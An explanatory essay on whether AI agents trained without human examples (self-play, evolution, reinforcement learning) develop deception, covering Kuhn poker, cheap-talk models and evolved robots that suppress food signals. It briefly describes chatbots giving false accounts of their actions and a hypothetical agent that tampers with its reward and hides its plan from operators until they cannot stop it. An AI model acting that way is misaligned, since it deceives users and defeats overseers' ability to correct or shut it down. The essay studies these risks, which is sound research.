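# Deception that emerges without human examples in self-play, evolutionary and multi-agent systems

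## The question and the terms it needs

Emergent deception is misleading behaviour that an artificial agent acquires during training without anyone programming it. For example, poker programs bet heavily on worthless hands, evolved robots stop signalling near food, and chatbots give users false accounts of what they have done. The survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with programmed deception, where designers make misleading an observer part of the training objective.

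The most familiar explanation for deception by AI is human text. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn to predict human writing, which includes propaganda, manipulative advertising and flattery. Chen and colleagues hold that models absorb strategies of deception and concealment from such material. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who directs the AI safety laboratory LawZero, similarly said in Communications of the ACM's *The Reasons AI May Act Secretive* that models tend to reflect human deception because developers train them to imitate or please humans. If deception comes from human text, would an AI that never saw a human example be free of it?

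At least one well-funded company plans to train AI without human examples. Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up launched by the former Google DeepMind researcher David Silver, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). It aims to reach superintelligence through trial-and-error learning. Two of its investors, Huang and Lin, describe the planned system in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation." Silver and Richard Sutton, another leading researcher in the field, speak of a coming "era of experience" in which systems learn from their own interactions instead of solely from human data. Sutton described this shift in a talk, Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025). According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, the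 two also suggest that continuous interaction may make AI safer because an agent could learn to recognise unintended consequences and adjust, which is a much weaker claim than that the agent would be honest.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) treat imitating humans and maximising reward as separate routes to deception. They argue that, because a computer stores an agent's reward as a number in memory, an agent capable enough to understand this could overwrite the number and collect the maximum reward forever, whatever task its operators had set. The operators would stop the agent if they noticed, so to get the most reward it would have to hide its plan until they no longer could. This reasoning doesn't require any human example of lying. But it concerns a hypothetical system far more capable than any game-playing program, and it holds only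 if training produces an agent that pursues reward itself. Existing small systems provide less dramatic evidence that researchers can check.

### Learning from examples and learning from a score

Imitation learning means training a system to reproduce recorded human behaviour. A programmer might give a chess program a hundred thousand human games and adjust it until it predicts the next move as often as possible. Training a language model to predict human text works the same way, with words instead of moves.

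In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, and actions that lead to higher reward become more likely. Kahn compares it to operant conditioning, in which psychologists shape an animal's behaviour with rewards. For example, a simulated robot in a maze might get one point for reaching the exit. At first it wanders at random, but the turns that came before the point become more frequent, and after many attempts it heads straight for the exit without ever having been shown the route.

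AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the professional Go player Lee Sedol in 2016, combined the two. It first learnt to predict the moves in recorded human games and then trained to win. Dean (2026) recounts in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the program's 37th move in the second game startled the commentators. Its engineers put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000, so a program that only imitated humans would almost never have played it. Go supplies only fixed rules and, in Dean's description, a single reward at the end, win or lose, and that was enough to make the program depart from the human play it had learnt.

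Self-play is training in which an agent improves by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. A noughts-and-crosses program that starts with random moves will soon lose to a version of itself that happens to take the centre square. Later versions all take the centre, so each new version faces a harder opponent than the last. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, counts self-play among the methods that led to success in computer Go, because it turns computing power into skill. He argues more broadly that in chess, Go and speech recognition, general methods that used more computation repeatedly beat programs with human knowledge built in. If he is right, systems that learn little from human examples will become more common regardless of what anyone concludes about their honesty.

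An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly copies the best-scoring controllers in a population, with random changes. A controller is the set of numbers that determines how a robot moves in response to what it senses. Suppose an experimenter starts a hundred wheeled robots with random controllers, then creates the next hundred by copying, with random changes, the controllers of the twenty that finish nearest a lamp. After enough generations, most of the robots drive to the lamp, although no robot has learnt anything in its lifetime.

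Learning from scratch means starting from random behaviour with only the rules and a score, and no human examples. It is different from self-play, though people often confuse the two. The 2016 AlphaGo trained on human games before playing against itself, while its successor AlphaZero learned through self-play without any human games.

### Hidden information and equilibrium

Hidden information is any fact known to one agent and not to another, such as the cards in a hand. Chess and Go have none about the position, since both players see the whole board. The best-known successes of learning from scratch are in games like these, where a player has almost nothing to lie about, so the lack of deception in AlphaZero's play is not evidence of honesty. Poker, or a negotiation in which each side keeps its priorities private, is a far better test of whether an agent learns to deceive.

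A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Rock-paper-scissors has a simple one. Let a win count 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and suppose one player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always answers with paper wins against rock and loses to scissors, for an average of

1/2 − 1/4 = +1/4 per round.

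If the first player instead picks each option a third of the time, every possible reply averages zero. When both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this pair of strategies is the equilibrium. The choices are random because an opponent could exploit a predictable pattern. The definition of equilibrium does not require fairness or truthfulness, so whether equilibrium play is honest depends on the game.

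### What counts as deception

Functional deception is behaviour that misleads a receiver and persists because misleading the receiver benefits the agent, whatever the agent represents internally. This is a weaker requirement than that for intentional deception, where the agent must act partly in order to cause a false belief. Biologists needed the looser definition first, because a firefly that lures its prey with a false mating flash presumably has no plan about the prey's beliefs.

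Chen and colleagues carry the idea over to AI with a formal definition. At time *t* a signaler emits a signal *Y*, the receiver forms a belief *X* about the state of things, and on that belief the receiver takes an action *A*. The signal is deceptive if

- the action brings the signaler an actual or potential gain,
- the action is a reasonable response to the belief, and
- the belief departs from what the signaler itself believes.

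The last condition suits a language model better than a robot with a few dozen connections, which can hardly be said to have beliefs. For simple agents, it is safer to compare the receiver's behaviour with the facts. For example, the receiving robot may drive past food as though there were none.

One misleading act is weak evidence of deception, because an error can pay off by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore look for a pattern. The signal should become more likely as its payoff rises, it should recur in similar circumstances, and intervening on it should change what the receiver believes and does. These tests don't require access to anything like a mind, so they can be used on evolved robots and card-playing programs.

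A poker player with a weak hand can illustrate the main kinds of misleading behaviour. The least demanding is *concealment*, which means withholding or suppressing information that others would use, without sending a false signal. The player hides the cards and shows no expression. Concealment misleads only when others draw conclusions from the missing signal. For example, if robots normally flash a light at food, a dark robot suggests that there is no food. Where nobody expects a signal, concealment is ordinary privacy, and "deception" is too strong a word for it.

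Next the player makes a large bet. Large bets usually accompany strong hands, so the others fold. The bet is a *false signal*, a signal that an agent sends for its own benefit outside the circumstances that led receivers to respond to it. It is also a *bluff*, an action that represents the agent's position as stronger or weaker than it is and benefits the agent because others respond to the false impression. Chen and colleagues reserve "bluffing" for exaggeration and call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". Here "bluff" covers both, because a card player who bets timidly on four aces also profits by misleading opponents about the hand.

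Finally, the player might say "I have two aces". A *false statement in language* needs words whose meaning the listener already relies on. An agent that has never been trained on human language cannot make one in English, so leaving out human text prevents false statements in English by definition. Agents that develop a code among themselves could still misuse it. A false sentence is also not deception on its own. Chen and colleagues class it as an error when a model cites a non-existent article because it lacks a real reference, unless the falsehood recurs and benefits the model. An earlier survey of the same name, *AI Deception* (2023), lists imitation among the ways language models mislead people, since they repeat common mistakes from their training data. It acknowledges that some readers will not call this deception, because the model may not "know" that it is producing false beliefs.

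### Deception in animals

Animals mislead one another without any human example to copy. A leaf-tailed gecko at rest relies on concealment, as its colour and body shape make it nearly invisible from a short distance. A plover with a nest on the ground misleads more actively. When a predator approaches, the plover walks away dragging one wing, and the predator follows what looks like an easy meal. Once the bird has drawn the predator far enough from the nest, it stops dragging its wing and flies off. The display is a false signal, and it works because a bird with a trailing wing usually cannot fly.

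That "usually" matters for machines as well. According to *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception*, receivers at evolutionary equilibrium must on the whole do better by responding to a signal than by ignoring it, which requires signals to be reliable on average. Reliability on average leaves room for cheating. The drongo, an African bird, gives false alarm calls that send meerkats running and then steals the food they drop. Suppose, to put invented numbers on it, that fleeing from a real hawk saves a meerkat the equivalent of ten meals and fleeing from a false alarm costs it one. If *p* is the share of alarms that are true, fleeing pays as long as

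10*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/11.

On those numbers nine alarms in ten could be false and the meerkat would still do well to run.

Whether any of these animals intends to deceive is a separate question, and researchers who study animal behaviour are wary of inferring intention from a single episode that a learned association would explain. The psychologist Robert Mitchell distinguished four levels of deception. The first is built-in appearance, such as the false eyespots on a butterfly. The second is a programmed act that another creature's presence triggers. The third is behaviour that the animal has at least partly learnt by trial and error, in which Mitchell included feigned injury. The fourth, the only one close to human deception, involves recognising what another animal believes, as when a chimpanzee misleads its companions about food.

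The lower levels have close counterparts in machine training. Evolutionary algorithms copy natural selection, and reinforcement learning works by trial and error. Biologists have run something like an evolutionary algorithm on beetles that play dead when threatened, breeding one line for long bouts of feigning and another for short ones. Bout length was heritable, and the long feigners had the advantage when the experimenters introduced a predator. Selection on a score, in this case survival, was enough to maintain the behaviour. These parallels don't show how often a given training method will produce deception in a machine.

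### How much human example a system has had

Systems vary in how much they rely on human examples, and even specialists describe this loosely. The summary of Google DeepMind's podcast episode *Is Human Data Enough?* (2025) describes both AlphaGo and AlphaZero as having learnt without prior human knowledge, which is true only of AlphaZero. It places language models, which depend on human data and feedback, at the opposite extreme. Two intermediate cases matter for deception. In one, people judge a system's results without demonstrating anything. In the other, the system learns from human dialogue before it trains for reward.

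| Human input | What the system learns from | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and score only | Its own trials, self-play or selection | Evolved robots; poker and Stratego programs; hide-and-seek and hidden-role agents; negotiators without human dialogue; unplanned cases in which an automatic test kept the score |
| Human judgements of its results | Ratings or comparisons of what it did | Unplanned cases in which a human evaluator was misled |
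| Human dialogue followed by reward | Recorded conversations, then success at the task | Negotiators that learnt from human bargaining |
| A pretrained language model | A vast body of human text, usually with reward training on top | Language-model agents in games and simulated workplaces |

The first row bears most directly on the question, since a misleading strategy that appears there cannot be a copy of a human one. The second row also has no human examples of deception, but the score depends on what a person can see, so a result that merely looks good scores as well as a good one. The lower two rows mix the possible causes. When a language-model agent lies to win a game, the lie may come from its training text, the reward or both, and we can't tell which from the behaviour alone. Some well-known examples belong lower in the table than their reputation suggests. Chen and colleagues cite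 the feints of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which showed opponents troops in one place while it attacked in another. AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human matches, so its feints are poor evidence of deception that emerges without human examples.

In every row, including the first, people write the rules and the scoring. Kahn notes that in reinforcement learning the person who trains the system sets the reward. In an evolutionary experiment, someone decides that reaching food earns points and that robots must compete for it. A programmer who codes the rules of poker has not shown the program any bluffs, but has created a game in which players cannot see one another's cards and the chips go to whoever is left when the others fold.

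## Why game theory predicts bluffing, and when it predicts honesty

Bluffing can be part of the best play in a game even when the calculation doesn't depend on how people actually play. Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950) shows this with a three-card version of poker small enough to solve by hand. Kuhn remarked that the psychological side of poker, such as nerve and reading faces, was supposed to put the game beyond mathematics.

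### A game with three cards

The deck holds a jack, a queen and a king. Each of two players puts one chip, the ante, into the pot and draws a card that the other can't see. Player one either bets one more chip or checks, which means passing without a bet. After a check, player two has the same choice. Whoever faces a bet must call, by matching it, or fold and give up the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

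Nobody should fold a king or call with a jack. Player one gains nothing by betting a queen, because player two would fold a jack and call with a king. The hard decisions are how often to bet a jack, which can win only if the other player folds, and how often to call with a queen.

In equilibrium, player one picks any number *a* between 0 and 1/3, bets a jack with probability *a* and bets a king with probability 3*a*. Player one is dealt jacks and kings equally often, so one bet in four is a bluff.

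This ratio comes from player two's position with a queen. After a bet the pot holds three chips, and a call costs one. If a share *q* of player one's bets are bluffs, then calling instead of folding gains player two an average of

3*q* − (1 − *q*) = 4*q* − 1 chips,

which is zero when *q* = 1/4. If player one bluffed more often than that, player two would call every time and the bluffs would lose money. If player one bluffed less often, player two would fold every queen, and player one would then do better by bluffing more. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, call this reasoning the indifference principle. When an opponent's best strategy is to mix two actions, a player should act so that the opponent gains equally from both.

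The same principle fixes how often player two should call with a queen. Suppose player one holds a jack. Checking always loses the ante, for a result of −1. If player one bets, then half the time player two has a king and calls, and player one loses two chips. The other half of the time player two has a queen and calls with some probability *c*. On average, betting the jack gives player one

½(−2) + ½[*c*(−2) + (1 − *c*)(1)] = −1 + ½(1 − 3*c*).

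This matches the −1 from checking when *c* = 1/3, so player two should call with one queen in three.

After a check, player two bets every king and bluffs with a third of the jacks, so one bet in four is again a bluff. If player one holds a queen, they then call with probability *a* + 1/3.

Player one's average result is the same for every permitted value of *a*, so it is easiest to calculate with *a* = 0, where player one always opens with a check. There are six equally likely deals.

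| Player one has | Player two has | What happens after player one checks | Average result for player one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | Player two checks and wins | −1 |
| Jack | King | Player two bets, player one folds | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | Player two bluffs a third of the time, and player one calls a third of the bluffs | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | Player two bets, and player one calls a third of the time | −4/3 |
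| King | Jack | Player two bluffs a third of the time, and player one calls | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | Player two checks and loses | +1 |

The results add up to −1/3. Dividing by six gives −1/18, so player one loses 1/18 of a chip per hand to player two on average. Kuhn attributed this disadvantage to having to act first.

### The price of never bluffing

Suppose player two never bets a jack. Any bet from player two now means a king, so player one can safely fold a queen. Player one also starts betting every king and a third of the jacks. When player two holds a king and bets after a check, player one folds, and player two collects only the ante that the king would have won anyway.

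We can calculate from Kuhn's table of payoffs that this policy lowers the best result player two can guarantee from winning 1/18 of a chip per hand to losing 1/18, a difference of about 11 chips over a hundred hands. *von Neumann and Newman Pokers with Finite Decks* (Krityakierne, Thanatipanonda and Zeilberger, 2024) solves a three-card game in which only player one may bet, and that game is also worth 1/18 of a chip per hand to player one. A player two who never bluffs therefore does no better than one who isn't allowed to bet at all.

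Player one can stop bluffing with a jack without doing worse on average, by setting *a* = 0. But 3*a* is then also 0, so player one never bets a king either. Kuhn called checking with a king "underbidding". Because player one now checks every card, a check reveals nothing about the card, so player one is concealing the king rather than sending a false signal. The concealment still makes money, because player two sometimes bluffs with a jack when player one has a king.

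If player one also gives up concealment, betting every king and never a jack, player two folds to every bet and the kings win only the ante. After a check, player two knows that player one has no king and can bet to force a hard choice when player one holds a queen. On Kuhn's payoffs, the best result player one can guarantee with this honest play is an average loss of 1/9 of a chip per hand, twice the equilibrium loss.

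Kuhn also found that bluffing disappears from the solution once the bet is twice the ante. At that size, a bluffer risks two chips to win a pot of two, so the bluff must succeed at least half the time. But a player with a jack faces a king half the time, and nobody folds a king. Even if the opponent folded every queen, the bluff would only break even. Player two then bets only with a king, so the bet is an honest signal, though player one still conceals every king by checking. Hidden cards and opposed interests are therefore not enough to make bluffing profitable.

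### Bluffing in larger games

Game theory also predicts bluffing in games without a three-card deck. John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, had already analysed a game in which each player receives a random number between 0 and 1 instead of a card, and only player one may bet. Krityakierne and colleagues explain that, with an ante of 1 and a bet of 2, player one should bet with any number above 7/9 and bluff with any number below 1/9. Player two should call with any number above 5/9. Player one wins 1/9 of a chip per hand on average, and they conclude that honest play is not the best strategy.

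Player one bluffs with the worst hands instead of mediocre ones because a mediocre hand often wins after a check, when the players compare numbers. If player one bets a mediocre hand, player two folds worse hands and calls with better ones. A number close to zero almost never wins a comparison, so player one gives up very little by betting it.

In this game one bet in three is a bluff, compared with one in four in Kuhn's. The larger bet accounts for the difference. Ferguson and Ferguson studied a simpler situation in which player one holds either a certain winner or a certain loser, and their formulas imply that bluffs should make up

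*b* / (2*A* + 2*b*)

of all bets, where *A* is the ante and *b* the bet. With both equal to 1 this is 1/4, and with a bet of 2 it is 1/3. There is a limit to this rule. If player one draws a winner often enough (at least three times in four when bet and ante are equal), player one should bet every hand and player two should fold every time. Player two is then like the meerkat that does well to run from every alarm, because enough of the alarms are real.

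Krityakierne and colleagues also used a computer to search for equilibria with finite decks, without assumptions about sensible poker. With seven cards and a bet of 2, each player has 128 possible rules for choosing which cards to bet or call. The program compared every rule with every other and found three equilibria. In all three, player one bets the 6, the 7 and the 1. The program found the bet on the 1 without human examples, but it did so by checking every possibility, which is very different from learning by trial and error.

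The bluff in that solution is also completely regular, since player one bets the lowest card every time. This depends on allowing only one bet size. Norman's *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* showed that von Neumann's equilibrium breaks down when player one can choose among many sizes. In that case, there is another equilibrium in which player one bluffs with low hands only some of the time.

### Can a player deceive someone who expects it?

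At equilibrium, player two knows exactly how often player one bluffs. Sobel (2019) argues in *Lying and Deception in Games* that player one can still deceive player two. On his definition, a message is deceptive if it leaves the receiver's beliefs further from the truth than some other available message would have.

Kuhn's game fits this definition. When *a* = 1/3, player one bets every king. If player one has a jack and player two has a queen, player two would know that player one had the jack if player one checked. If player one bets instead, player two must consider a king three times as likely as a jack. That estimate is correct across many hands, but it misleads player two in this one because player one has the jack.

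Player two could avoid falling for bluffs by calling every bet whenever it held a queen. Player one would then stop bluffing and collect an extra chip whenever a king met a queen. With Kuhn's payoffs, this player two could guarantee no better than a loss of 1/18 per hand, the same as if it never bluffed. A player who wants to do well in this game has to let some bluffs succeed.

### Cheap talk between partly opposed players

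Poker is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. But most communication is between parties whose interests partly agree. For example, an adviser and a minister may both want to spend more on the military when a conflict is serious, but the adviser always wants to spend somewhat more than the minister does.

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much such an adviser would reveal. Their model uses cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and bind nobody. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare works through the standard example. The sender observes a number *t*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender then sends a message, and the receiver chooses an action *y*. Their payoffs are

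receiver: −(*y* − *t*)²
sender: −(*y* − *t* − *β*)².

The receiver wants the action to match *t*. The sender wants it to be higher by *β*, the bias, which both of them know.

Complete honesty is impossible at equilibrium for any bias *β* above zero. If the receiver believed every report, a sender who saw 0.5 would report 0.5 + *β* and get the action it wanted. The receiver would then have reason to stop believing the reports.

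A less precise message can survive. Suppose the sender says only whether *t* is "low" or "high", with the boundary at some cutoff *c*. After "low" the receiver chooses the midpoint of the lower range, *c*/2. After "high" it chooses (1 + *c*)/2. A sender who observes exactly *c* must gain equally from the two messages, so its preferred action, *c* + *β*, has to lie halfway between the receiver's two actions. This gives

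*c* + *β* = ½[*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2], so *c* = 1/2 − 2*β*.

With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3 and the receiver chooses 0.15 or 0.65. A sender who sees 0.25 would like the action to be 0.35. Saying "high" would produce 0.65, which is further from 0.35 than 0.15 is, so the sender says "low", which is true. Exaggerating is unattractive here because the language is too coarse to allow a small exaggeration.

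With a smaller bias, the sender can use more than two messages. Each range must be longer than the one below it by 4*β*, so messages about higher values are vaguer. An equilibrium with *k* different messages exists only if *β* is less than 1/[2*k*(*k* − 1)]. The table shows the most informative equilibrium for several biases. Its last column shows how much the receiver's average squared error falls compared with having no message.

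| Bias | Most messages possible | Reduction in the receiver's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0% |

When the bias is 1/4 or more, messages carry no information, even though the two sides still agree that a higher *t* calls for a higher action. Crawford and Sobel proved the general pattern for a wide class of preferences. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

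### Vagueness is not the same as fooling someone

The sender in this model deliberately conceals information. But the receiver knows the cutoff, so with a bias of 0.1, it takes "high" to mean "between 0.3 and 1" and acts on that. When a student asked the MIT lecturer about the sender's lying, the lecturer replied that it wasn't really lying, since the sender truthfully reports which side of the cutoff the number is on.

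Sobel shows that any equilibrium of this model can use messages that are all true but incomplete. He also shows that the players could swap the labels, so that the sender said "low" for high numbers and the receiver understood. Every message would then be literally false, but nobody would be worse informed. Similarly, if every referee writes in letters of recommendation that an average student is "excellent", and every employer knows this, the letters contain lies but don't deceive the employers.

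Vagueness can still hurt the receiver in particular cases. If *t* is 0.31 and the bias is 0.1, the sender says "high" and the receiver chooses 0.65. If the sender had said "low", the receiver would have chosen 0.15, which is closer to *t*. Sobel calls a message like this damaging. The receiver knows that such cases will occur, but it would do worse on average if it ignored all messages.

A receiver that takes reports literally does much worse, because the sender always reports *t* + *β* and the receiver is always wrong by *β* in the sender's favour. In the standard example, cheap talk fools only a receiver that hasn't worked out the sender's incentives.

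That doesn't hold for all cheap talk. Sobel gives an example with two possible states, good and bad. The sender always says "good" in the good state and sometimes says "good" in the bad state. Under suitable preferences this is an equilibrium, and saying "good" in the bad state is deceptive because saying "bad" would have revealed the truth. This is the same pattern as in Kuhn's game with *a* = 1/3, where player one always bets with a king and sometimes with a jack.

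### Costs, proof and reputation

Signals can be more informative when they are hard to send. The usual example, which the MIT lecture also uses, is a university degree. An employer can't learn much by asking applicants whether they are good workers, because they will all say yes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that employers pay 40 more to a worker they believe to be able, and that the time and effort of getting a degree is as bad as losing 20 for an able worker and 50 for a less able one. Only able workers will get degrees, so employers can rely on a degree as a sign of ability. If the course became easier, so that the 50 fell to 30, everyone would enrol and the degree would stop being informative. The signal has to be harder to send for those who would use it falsely, and hard enough to outweigh what they would gain.

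A poker bet is a costly signal of this kind, since a player who bets with a jack loses more when the opponent calls. In Kuhn's game, this extra loss is too small to prevent bluffing when the bet is one chip, but large enough when the bet is two chips. Honesty that relies on costly signals can also be wasteful. Sobel points out that workers would not pay for education that adds nothing to their productivity if employers could see their ability directly.

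*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but can't lie. For example, if sellers' products have certified grades from 1 to 10, sellers with a 10 will show their certificates. Buyers then conclude that a seller who shows nothing has at most a 9, so sellers with a 9 do better by showing theirs, and so on down the scale until only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain by doing so. The argument depends on buyers knowing that every seller has a certificate. Sobel notes that partial disclosure can persist at equilibrium when the receiver isn't sure that the sender has any information. A seller with a bad grade can then pass for one who never had the product tested.

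Repeated dealings can make even cheap talk honest. Suppose an adviser would gain 5 from one lie but earns 1 from each future meeting as long as the client trusts the adviser. If the chance of another meeting is always *d*, the expected number of future meetings is *d*/(1 − *d*). Honesty pays when

*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5, or *d* ≥ 5/6.

This assumes that the client discovers the lie, remembers who told it and stops listening. If the client discovers only half of all lies, future dealings have to be worth twice as much to deter one. An agent that meets each anonymous partner only once has no reputation to lose. Repetition doesn't help in two-player poker either, because the players have no shared gains to lose through distrust. In Kuhn's game, the equilibrium result is still −1/18 per hand after a thousand hands.

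### When deception pays, and whether a learner will find it

Deception can benefit the sender at equilibrium only when the sender has hidden information. If the receiver knows everything the sender knows, no signal can mislead it. Their interests must also conflict to some degree. Sobel proves that when sender and receiver want the same outcome, no equilibrium message leaves the receiver worse off than another message would have. The receiver must also still respond to the signal, since a bluff against an opponent who never folds only loses chips. Receivers keep responding only while enough of the signals are honest, as with animal alarm calls.

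These conditions make deception possible without guaranteeing it, as Kuhn's game with the larger bet shows. They also don't depend on human examples, because hidden information and conflicting interests can arise between robots competing for food or programs bargaining over goods, as they do between people.

However, a theorem about equilibrium doesn't guarantee that learning algorithms will reach one, or determine which one they will reach if there are several. In Kuhn's game, player one bluffs with a third of all jacks in one equilibrium and with none in another. The cheap-talk model always has an equilibrium in which the sender's messages are meaningless and the receiver ignores them.

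An agent's opponents during training also affect what it learns. In Kuhn's game, betting with a jack earns an average of −1 + ½(1 − 3*c*), where *c* is how often the opponent calls with a queen. If the opponent calls with half its queens, betting a jack averages −1.25 against −1 for checking, so a learning program should bluff less. If the opponent always folds queens, the same bet averages −0.5, and the program should bluff with every jack. A program trained only against poor players could therefore learn to bluff always or never.

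Economists have tested learning algorithms in the cheap-talk model, with conflicting results. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) simulated a sender and a receiver that both used reinforcement learning and had no memory of earlier rounds. The pair converged to Nash equilibrium. The messages became less informative as the bias grew, and at intermediate biases they carried as much information as in the best or second-best equilibrium the theory allows.

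In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) had only the sender learn. It used Q-learning, which here means keeping a running average of the payoff from each message in each state and choosing the better messages more often. The receiver knew the sender's current strategy and always gave the best response to it. When the sender had no bias, it learnt to communicate even if its messages started out meaningless, and any stable outcome achieved at least 98% of the possible benefit in their main setting.

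Calvano and colleagues proved that no stable outcome exists when the sender has a bias, so this sender can't settle into any of Sobel and Crawford's equilibria. In their simulations, the sender used one message for all the highest states. For lower states it kept drifting towards whichever message currently stood for the next state up, the receiver adjusted, and the drift began again. The sender was always trying to exaggerate, yet both sides did better on average than in the best equilibrium of the original model. The exaggeration didn't fool the receiver, but only because Calvano and colleagues assumed that it knew the sender's policy at every step. A receiver that learnt more slowly than the sender might believe each new exaggeration until it caught up.

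## Robots that evolved to hide food and send misleading signals

Simple robots can evolve misleading behaviour when they have information that others lack and compete with one another. The best-known evidence comes from Lausanne, Switzerland, where the engineers Sara Mitri and Dario Floreano, the biologist Laurent Keller and their colleagues evolved robots that looked for food and could switch on a blue light. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, found that the robots usually evolved honest signals. But when unrelated robots competed individually, they lit up mainly when far from the food, and other robots still tended to drive towards the light.

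### The arena and the score

Ten robots start at random positions in a square arena three metres wide. A food source stands near one corner and a poison source near the opposite corner. Both glow red, so a robot can tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc under each one, which is grey for food and black for poison.

Each trial lasts one minute, divided into 1,200 steps. A robot gains a point for every step it spends at the food and loses a point for every step at the poison. Its score is the total over ten trials. It gets no points for lighting up or misleading another robot.

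Deception can still benefit a robot in this arena. A robot at the food has information that the others lack, and their interests conflict because only eight of the ten robots fit around the food and they sometimes push one another away. Switching on the light carries no penalty in itself, but a robot that attracts others to the food may lose its place.

Every run began with random genomes, so the first robots drove and lit up at random. Each generation had 100 colonies of ten robots. The program selected a fifth of the robots, recombined their genomes, added random changes and built the next 100 colonies from the results. Floreano and colleagues continued this for 500 generations and repeated each treatment 20 times. The robots evolved in a simulation that modelled their physics. Afterwards, the researchers loaded an evolved genome into real robots, which behaved as the simulated ones had.

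### A controller with thirty numbers

The robots needed only a simple controller to do this. In the 2007 study, it was a neural network with ten inputs and three outputs. Eight inputs measured the red and blue light in each quarter of the robot's field of view, and the other two registered food and poison. Two outputs drove the left and right tracks, and the third controlled the robot's own light.

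Each input connects to each output through a weight between −1 and 1, which makes 30 weights. The genome stores each weight as eight binary digits, or 240 digits in all. Mutation changes each digit with a probability of 1%, so a new genome has 2.4 changes on average.

One strongly negative weight, from the food input to the light, is enough to hide the food. The controller multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results, and turns the light on if the sum is above zero. In an invented example, the weight from the food input is −0.9 and the other inputs together contribute +0.4. At the food, the food input is 1, so the sum is −0.5 and the light turns off. After the robot leaves, the food input shrinks by 5% every step, and the light comes back on in less than a second.

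This network does not represent what another robot believes, so any deception here is functional, not intentional. *After 150 years of watching*, a 2022 commentary on the study of animal behaviour, cites the Lausanne work as a sign that functionally deceptive behaviour may emerge at low levels of complexity.

### When the robots signalled honestly

Floreano and colleagues varied two possible causes of honesty: relatedness and the level of selection. Each colony consisted of either ten robots with identical genomes or ten unrelated robots. The program selected either the 200 highest-scoring robots, whichever colonies they came from, or every robot in the 20 highest-scoring colonies, including the poor performers. Combining the two variables gave four treatments.

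Each treatment had its own control, in which the robots evolved with their lights disabled. Even without communication, related robots selected by colony found food most efficiently and unrelated robots selected by colony did worst. Comparing the four treatments directly would have confused the effects of signalling with these differences.

Honest communication evolved in both treatments with related robots, and among unrelated robots when whole colonies were selected together. In a doctoral thesis on these experiments, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, Mitri (2009) reports that the lights raised performance by 14% to 17% in colonies of related robots and by 7% in colonies of unrelated robots selected together.

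The robots evolved different signals in different runs. When related robots were selected by colony, they lit up near the food in 12 of the 20 runs and approached the light. In the other eight runs they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Both arrangements are honest. Players in a cheap-talk game can likewise swap the labels on their messages without misleading anyone.

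Colonies that signalled food scored about 32% higher than those that signalled poison. Floreano and colleagues suggest this is because a robot can keep its light on the whole time it feeds, and because others can see the blue light even when feeding robots block their view of the red. Yet no colony in this treatment switched from the poison signal to the food signal in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed only its signal, or only its response, would have disrupted a working system.

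When unrelated robots competed individually, however, they tended to light up far from the food in all 20 runs. Their average score was 4.7% lower than in colonies without lights, so being able to communicate made these robots worse off as a group. In 17 of the 20 runs they still tended to approach blue light, although one might expect them to have evolved to avoid it or at least ignore it.

### How a cue became something to hide

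Biologists' distinction between a cue and a signal helps explain the attraction. A cue is information that an animal gives off by accident, as when a predator sees that a bird has a broken wing. A signal is a trait or behaviour that evolved because of its effect on others, such as the plover's feigned injury.

Cues also help explain how communication can begin. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics*, a 2020 review, points out that a signal and the response to it have to evolve together, since either may be useless or harmful on its own. A cue avoids this problem because it exists before anyone responds to it.

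Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, investigated whether the blue light had started as a cue. They used unrelated robots selected individually, and added an eleventh, constant input to the controller. In a control experiment, every robot's light was on at random half the time, and evolution could not change this. The light still came to indicate where the food was, because robots that had evolved to find the food and stay there crowded around it, and a crowd of randomly blinking robots gives off more light than an empty floor. From the third generation onwards, blue light was significantly stronger near the food. After the ninth, robots tended to drive towards the light.

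To measure how much the light revealed, Mitri and colleagues ranked the four quarters of each robot's view from brightest to dimmest in blue. They then calculated how often the food lay in each. If these shares are *p*₁ to *p*₄, the uncertainty about the food's direction is

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + *p*₃ ln *p*₃ + *p*₄ ln *p*₄),

and the information in the light is

*I* = (ln 4 − *H*) / ln 4.

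*I* is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter, and 1 if it is always in the brightest quarter. For example, *I* would be 0.12 if the food were in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time.

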